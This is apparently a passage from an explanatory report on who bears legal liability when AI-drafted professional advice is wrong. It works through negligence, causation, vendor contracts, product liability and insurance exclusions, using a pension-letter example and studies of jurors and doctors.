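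The reply is much weaker for staff whose employer requires them to use AI. Suppose an adviser needs 25 minutes to check a letter and her manager gives her 40 letters a day. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours. She can skip checks, miss her targets or refuse, and she may lose her job if she refuses. The SRA's notice mentions this conflict only for in-house solicitors. It says they should consider whether their employer's interest in using more AI might conflict with their professional duties, but leaves them to resolve the conflict themselves.

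The American Bar Association's model rules give junior lawyers slightly more protection. Junior lawyers remain bound by their professional duties when following orders, but they don't break the rules by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question about those duties. This would protect an associate whose partner had reasonably decided that checking a sample was enough, but not one whose partner told her to file citations that nobody had checked.

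It is fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. The reviewer should answer for errors that a careful professional would have found in the time available, and the manager who set the workload and chose the tool should answer for any others. The firm's records should therefore show how much time each reviewer had. If a firm makes AI compulsory, it should also give staff written authority to stop using it on any case, and exclude those cases from their targets.

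## Work out who pays when the advice is wrong

A regulator can discipline an adviser without the client getting any money back. To be compensated, the client has to claim against someone who is legally liable and can pay. She can take a complaint about a UK financial firm to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, but its awards are capped. In court, the main question is usually whether the adviser was negligent.

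*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), is the fullest account of how English law treats AI errors. The taskforce, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version in July 2026. The statement's main conclusion is that existing law can deal with these cases. It doesn't bind any court, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*.

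Vos said that few cases have reached the courts, the Law Gazette reported. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* notes that lawyers' AI errors have so far led mainly to court sanctions rather than negligence claims by clients. *Ayinde* and *Cork* fit that pattern, as does an October 2025 Birmingham case, described in CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*, in which a judge made a lawyer pay wasted costs over fictitious authorities. In June 2026 a Michigan appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay damages and expenses for relying on invented precedent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Attorney's AI Use Results in Sanctions by Appeals Court* (2026). These penalties were for misleading courts. How a court would treat a client who received bad AI-drafted advice must still be predicted largely from older cases.

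### The five steps of a negligence claim

Suppose an AI-drafted letter recommends that the 58-year-old client merge her two pensions, but omits the guaranteed annuity rate in the smaller one. The adviser approves the letter and the client merges them. The smaller pension holds £80,000, and the guarantee would have paid her 9% of that, or £7,200 a year, from age 65. Without it, £80,000 buys £4,800 a year at a market rate of 6%. Buying the missing £2,400 a year at the same rate would cost £40,000, ignoring tax, investment growth and the years before she retires.

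To recover that sum, the client has to establish five things:

1. **Duty.** The adviser owed her a duty of care. This is easy to show, because the firm accepted her as a client.
2. **Standard of care.** The *standard of care* is the level of skill and care that a court expects of a competent professional. Using AI does not lower it.
3. **Breach.** The adviser fell below that standard, for instance by not reading the scheme's terms.
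4. **Causation.** She would have kept the guarantee if the adviser had done the job properly.
5. **Loss.** She lost money, and the loss is of a kind that the adviser had a duty to protect her from.

Causation could easily defeat this claim. The client has a mortgage to clear and a husband who is ill, so she might have given up the guarantee for cash anyway. English courts treat a claimant's own choice as all or nothing, so she recovers the full £40,000 if she would probably have kept the guarantee, and nothing otherwise. Where the outcome depended on somebody else, courts can award a share of the loss. If a prompt warning would have given her a 40% chance of persuading the old scheme to take her back, that lost chance might be worth £16,000.

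The last step limits claims to the risk the professional was asked about. In a judge's well-known example, a doctor carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound, and the mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled. If an avalanche injures him, the doctor isn't liable, because the injury has nothing to do with his knee.

A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. A claimant in England normally has six years to sue for negligence, or three years from discovering the problem if that is later, but no more than 15 years from the negligent act unless the defendant deliberately concealed it. A client who discovers the omission at 75 is two years past the 15-year limit.

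### Careful checks, superficial checks and ignored warnings

The same missing guarantee can lead to very different results, depending on what the adviser did. The outcomes below are based on ordinary negligence principles and assume the client would have kept the guarantee if she had known about it.

| What the adviser did | Breach? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Read all the scheme's papers and asked the provider, which wrongly said there was no guarantee | Probably not | The firm owes nothing; the client may have a claim against the provider |
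| Read only the AI draft, when the guarantee was in the scheme's terms | Yes | The firm owes £40,000 |
| Read only the AI draft, but the papers omitted the guarantee and the provider would have denied it | Yes | The firm owes nothing, because a proper check would also have missed it |
| Deleted the tool's correct warning about a guarantee without opening the terms | Yes | The firm owes £40,000, and the log makes the claim hard to defend |
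| Deleted the warning after the provider wrongly confirmed in writing that the guarantee had lapsed | Probably not | The firm owes nothing; the client may have a claim against the provider |

In a recent case that did not involve AI, a court found a law firm negligent for a superficial check. *Court finds law firm negligent over "simple human error"* (Rose, 2026) reports that an investment company, MPP, drafted a charge over a house to secure £180,000 and asked the Manchester firm Ratio Law to check it. A partner accidentally deleted the words stating the amount, and MPP later had to give up the charge because it no longer identified any sum. The judge found that the partner had read the draft quickly and carelessly because she thought she had agreed to do only the bare minimum. In November 2026 he ordered the firm to pay £100,000 plus interest. A firm that sells a quick check of an AI draft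 should therefore agree in writing what the check covers.

A careful reviewer can still miss an error, and the law has no settled way of dealing with the catch rates measured in experiments. If competent advisers miss 40% of planted errors, an adviser could argue that missing one was not negligent. But the same figure could count against a firm that knew about it and kept the same review procedure. McNerlin, McArdle and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, expect claims to depend on whether the reviewer had a realistic opportunity to find the error. An adviser with five minutes to check each letter has little opportunity, so the firm that set the workload is more obviously in breach.

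An adviser can override the tool without being negligent, since professionals are there partly to disagree with it, but the reason matters. "These warnings are usually wrong" is a poor reason, even if it is true. If only one in 20 of the tool's warnings about guarantees is correct, and a missed guarantee means a £40,000 loss, ignoring a warning still carries an expected loss of £2,000, while checking the scheme's terms takes a few minutes.

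### How mock jurors treat doctors who reject AI advice

Judges decide almost all negligence claims in England, but juries decide many American malpractice cases. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient was harmed. Participants judged doctors more leniently for accepting advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting it.

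*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI findings affect whether mock jurors hold a radiologist liable for a missed diagnosis. In one scenario, a radiologist failed to spot a brain bleed. About half of the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Telling participants about the AI's error rates tended to reduce their support for the patient.

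Participants in both experiments read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. The results still suggest that the adviser who deleted a correct warning would fare worse before an American jury than one whose tool gave no warning. Jurors know the warning was right, but the adviser did not know that at the time. A firm can counter this hindsight by recording why the adviser disagreed with the warning.

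### Nineteen doctors on the legal risk of using AI

Doctors worry about this kind of record. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US doctors, from first-year residents to experienced clinicians, for *It's still 100% on me*, a study released in November. The researchers showed them a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses, and asked how they would use it as the doctor in charge at a large hospital.

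The doctors compared the tool with the safety warnings in their records software, which they must click to confirm they have read. The click becomes part of the medical record, and they did not know whether viewing an AI recommendation would count in the same way. One wanted to tick a box to correct the tool but worried about how that would look in a lawsuit after a bad outcome. Another would give the tool only the text already in the patient's notes. A third doubted that finding errors in the software was part of the job, and would email the medical director instead of using the feedback button.

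That caution could make care less safe, because a hospital needs those error reports to fix the tool for everyone else. It could also make doctors less open with patients. One doctor preferred not to tell patients about the AI for fear of losing their trust.

The doctors suggested that the tool show professional and hospital guidelines beside each recommendation, so that they could see when it departed from accepted practice. They also wanted to consult a colleague and record the conversation, as they do now in difficult cases. One had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted another provider, departed from the guidelines and was found liable. The doctor who testified expected a court to treat AI advice in the same way.

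The study describes doctors' fears but didn't measure how often courts use such records against them. The researchers recruited partly through their own networks, and the tool was imaginary. A hospital could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what each click records and by keeping reports of software faults separate from patients' notes, though it can't promise that a court will never see those reports.

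### How custom sets the standard of care

Under the 1957 English case *Bolam*, a professional is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts as proper. *Bolitho*, a 1997 House of Lords decision, added that the practice must withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) confirms that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI.

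Under the requirement of logic, a profession cannot protect itself by adopting a careless habit. In *Edward Wong Finance*, a 1984 appeal from Hong Kong, solicitors followed the local custom of handing over a lender's money before receiving the property documents, and the other side's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held that the solicitors were negligent to follow the custom because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid. If most advisers came to approve AI drafts after a quick skim, a court could find them negligent for the same reason.

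Common practice among advisers matters less when the complaint is that the adviser failed to explain a risk. In *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), the High Court declined to use the *Bolam* test to decide how much a financial adviser must tell a client about risk. Omitting the guarantee was partly a failure to explain a risk, so evidence that other advisers would also have left it out might not help the firm.

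Guidance from professional bodies will also influence courts, but Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out in *The evolving standard* that following it isn't a complete defence. They expect the evidence to focus on what the tool was for, what checks the professional made and what the client knew. The UKJT's examples of possible negligence include failing to investigate or test a tool, failing to understand its limits and failing to maintain appropriate human oversight.

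### Whether failing to use AI could be negligent

The UKJT also says that a professional could be liable for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists its three examples:

- a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among more transactions than people could realistically examine
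- a solicitor who does not suggest that a client consider AI-assisted review of a very large set of documents

The principle is sound, because ignoring any other effective tool can be negligent. But a claimant would have to prove all five steps, and the standard of care would be hard to prove while adoption is uneven. DAC Beachcroft notes that firms differ widely in their resources and support, so it is unclear what a competent professional now uses. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell add that confidentiality, cost, unreliability or a client's instructions may justify not using AI. They advise firms to consider those reasons at the time, because a general objection invented after a claim will be much less convincing.

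Relying on custom also means that if every firm waits for the others to adopt a tool, no custom of using it develops, and nobody is negligent for ignoring it. An American court refused to treat custom as decisive in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*, after two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

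In a later case, Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. This is close to the break-even rule for reviewing drafts. In the earlier pension example, 1.2% of letters still contained a material error after review (3% × 40%). A second tool that found half of the remaining errors would prevent an expected loss of £240 per letter (0.6% × £40,000). A firm would struggle to justify doing without the tool if it cost £2 a letter. English judges weigh risk against cost less formally, and courts in both countries usually give more weight to professional custom than Hand's formula does.

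Causation may be easier to prove in these cases than in most others. A claimant can run the tool on her own scan or pension file and see whether it finds the problem. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the UKJT expects experts to run such experiments. They would need the version available at the time, and should run it repeatedly because results vary. If the 2026 version found the guarantee in nine runs out of ten, the client could argue convincingly that using it would have prevented her loss.

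The auditor's case is the strongest of the three because people cannot do the work unaided. The argument is weaker for a single pension letter, because a careful adviser can find the guarantee by reading the terms. If she does not read them, the client can make the much simpler claim that she should have.

### The firm as employer, and a possible gap

The client will usually claim against the firm. An employer is *vicariously liable* for an employee's negligence at work, which means it must pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. The firm is also liable if it breaks its contract with the client.

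Replacing an employee with software may weaken this protection. If a trainee carelessly leaves out the guarantee and a supervisor misses the omission despite a careful check, the firm must pay for the trainee's negligence. If software leaves it out, no employee was negligent in writing the letter. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person. The client would have to show that somebody was careless in choosing, testing or checking the tool.

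Hospitals are different because they owe patients a *non-delegable duty*, which they cannot pass to someone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the UKJT's view that a hospital is likely to be liable for harm caused by AI in breach of that duty, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

It is less clear how far a client's contract with an advice firm would close the gap. McNerlin and colleagues say that a professional who delegates to a tool remains responsible for its output, but firms usually promise to take reasonable care, not to guarantee the result. The client's best argument is that she paid for competent advice, so the letter should meet the same standard whether a person or a tool wrote it. A firm could settle the question by promising to treat the tool's errors as if an employee had made them.

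### What the vendor and developer might pay

A firm that compensates a client may try to recover the money from the vendor that supplied the tool. Moore Barlow's *The AI shift financial advisers cannot ignore* advises firms to obtain a promise that the system meets an objective specification, and indemnities for risks such as data breaches. Vendors commonly limit their liability, often to the fees paid over the previous year. If a firm pays £12,000 a year for a tool that omits guarantees from 50 clients' letters, and each client loses £40,000 as a result, the losses total £2 million. The firm might recover only £12,000 of that from the vendor. A court can strike down an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but a firm should not rely on that.

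A vendor's accuracy promise may protect the firm less than it appears to. If the vendor promises that 98% of letters will be free of material errors and the tool drafts 2,500 a year, 50 could contain such errors without giving the firm a claim under the promise. A more useful clause would set a separate limit for serious omissions and require the vendor to report known faults promptly.

Moore Barlow also suggests that advisers limit their own liability in their client terms. They have much less room to do this with consumers. FCA rules prevent firms from excluding duties they owe clients under the regulatory system, and consumer law restricts attempts to avoid the duty of reasonable care. A firm may therefore owe its client the full loss while its vendor owes the firm very little.

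The client could try suing the developer directly for negligence. Whittaker says the UKJT thinks the developer of a narrow application is more exposed than the developer of a general-purpose model, who is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. The claim is harder if the loss is purely financial, because English courts then usually require the defendant to have taken on some responsibility towards the claimant, and the developer of a general model has probably never heard of the pension client. A firm that compensates her can ask the court to make another party contribute, but only if that party is also legally liable for her loss.

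Product liability law offers patients more than it offers pension clients. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, producers can be liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The UKJT thinks pure software is unlikely to count as a product, and the Law Commission plans to review the Act. Extending the Act to pure software would not be enough to help clients recover lost pension income, because it currently covers only injury, death and some property damage.

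The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software and AI. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain damage to property or data, but not for financial loss alone. If the pension client lived in Ireland, she could not use the directive to recover her guarantee, but a patient injured by faulty diagnostic software might recover lost earnings as well as compensation for the injury. The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability that would have helped claimants prove fault.

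### Professional indemnity insurance and AI exclusions

Professional indemnity insurance pays claims that a firm could not afford itself, so whether the client receives her money may depend on the policy's wording. McNerlin and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI exclusions were not yet standard in the UK, though insurers there were starting to raise concerns like those in the more cautious American market. The American insurer W. R. Berkley, for example, has drafted an exclusion for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. If such a clause applied to the pension letter, the firm could lose its cover even though an adviser had read and approved the draft.

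Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* urges insurers to choose deliberately between covering AI and excluding it. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well cover a careless adviser, because the claim is still about professional negligence. It is less certain to cover a promise to compensate clients without proof of fault, since many policies exclude liability that a firm takes on voluntarily. Solicitors in England and Wales have more protection than most professionals, because the SRA requires their insurance to meet minimum terms that limit the exclusions an insurer may use against a client's claim.

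A mistake may also go unnoticed for years. Most professional indemnity policies cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If the client discovers the missing guarantee in 2036, the firm will have to claim on its 2036 policy, which may exclude AI. McNerlin and colleagues give the similar example of a will drafted in 2026 with an error that is discovered many years later. A firm that writes pension letters or wills should ask its broker about cover for past work at every renewal, and about *run-off cover*, which continues after a firm closes.

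One fault can also affect many clients. If a policy treats related claims as one claim with a limit of £3 million, and 100 clients each lose £40,000, the losses exceed the limit by £1 million. The firm has to pay the difference, and if it fails, clients may have to turn to a compensation scheme, which has its own limits.

Insurers have good reason to ask how a firm checks its AI drafts. McNerlin and colleagues contrast rigorous, documented review with cursory approval by someone who lacks the expertise or time to examine the work. A firm that measures what share of errors its reviewers catch and limits their workload can show an underwriter which kind of review it does.

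### Who pays when no professional reviewed the case

When no one reviews the advice before it goes out, as the Utah pilots and Garfield may eventually allow, a client can't prove negligence by pointing to a reviewer's mistake. The client has to look at the firm's earlier decisions, such as whether it tested the tool, excluded difficult cases and monitored the results. On the earlier figures, reviewing every case was worth the cost for pension advice but not for routine letters, so leaving pension advice unreviewed would be much harder to defend.

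A firm cannot avoid liability by treating its chatbot as a separate adviser. Whittaker says a business will generally be liable for a negligent misstatement by a chatbot it presented as communicating on its behalf. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and awarded him about C$800. A client who ignores a clear warning may receive less in damages, although Mills & Reeve note that people using AI privately are less likely to be found careless.

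Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her pension is in a worse position. No advice firm has accepted her as a client, the developer's terms probably limit its liability, and she has no adviser's insurance to claim against. Unless she can show that the developer took on responsibility for the answer, she will probably bear the loss.

Even a well-run automated service will harm some clients without anyone being negligent. For low-value work, the firm can offer compensation without requiring proof of fault. If 1% of routine letters contain a material error and each error costs the client £400, full compensation would cost an average of £4 per letter, plus administration. That is much less than the £15 it costs to review each letter. Clients would still have to discover the errors, so the firm should pay automatically when it finds one in its own sampling.
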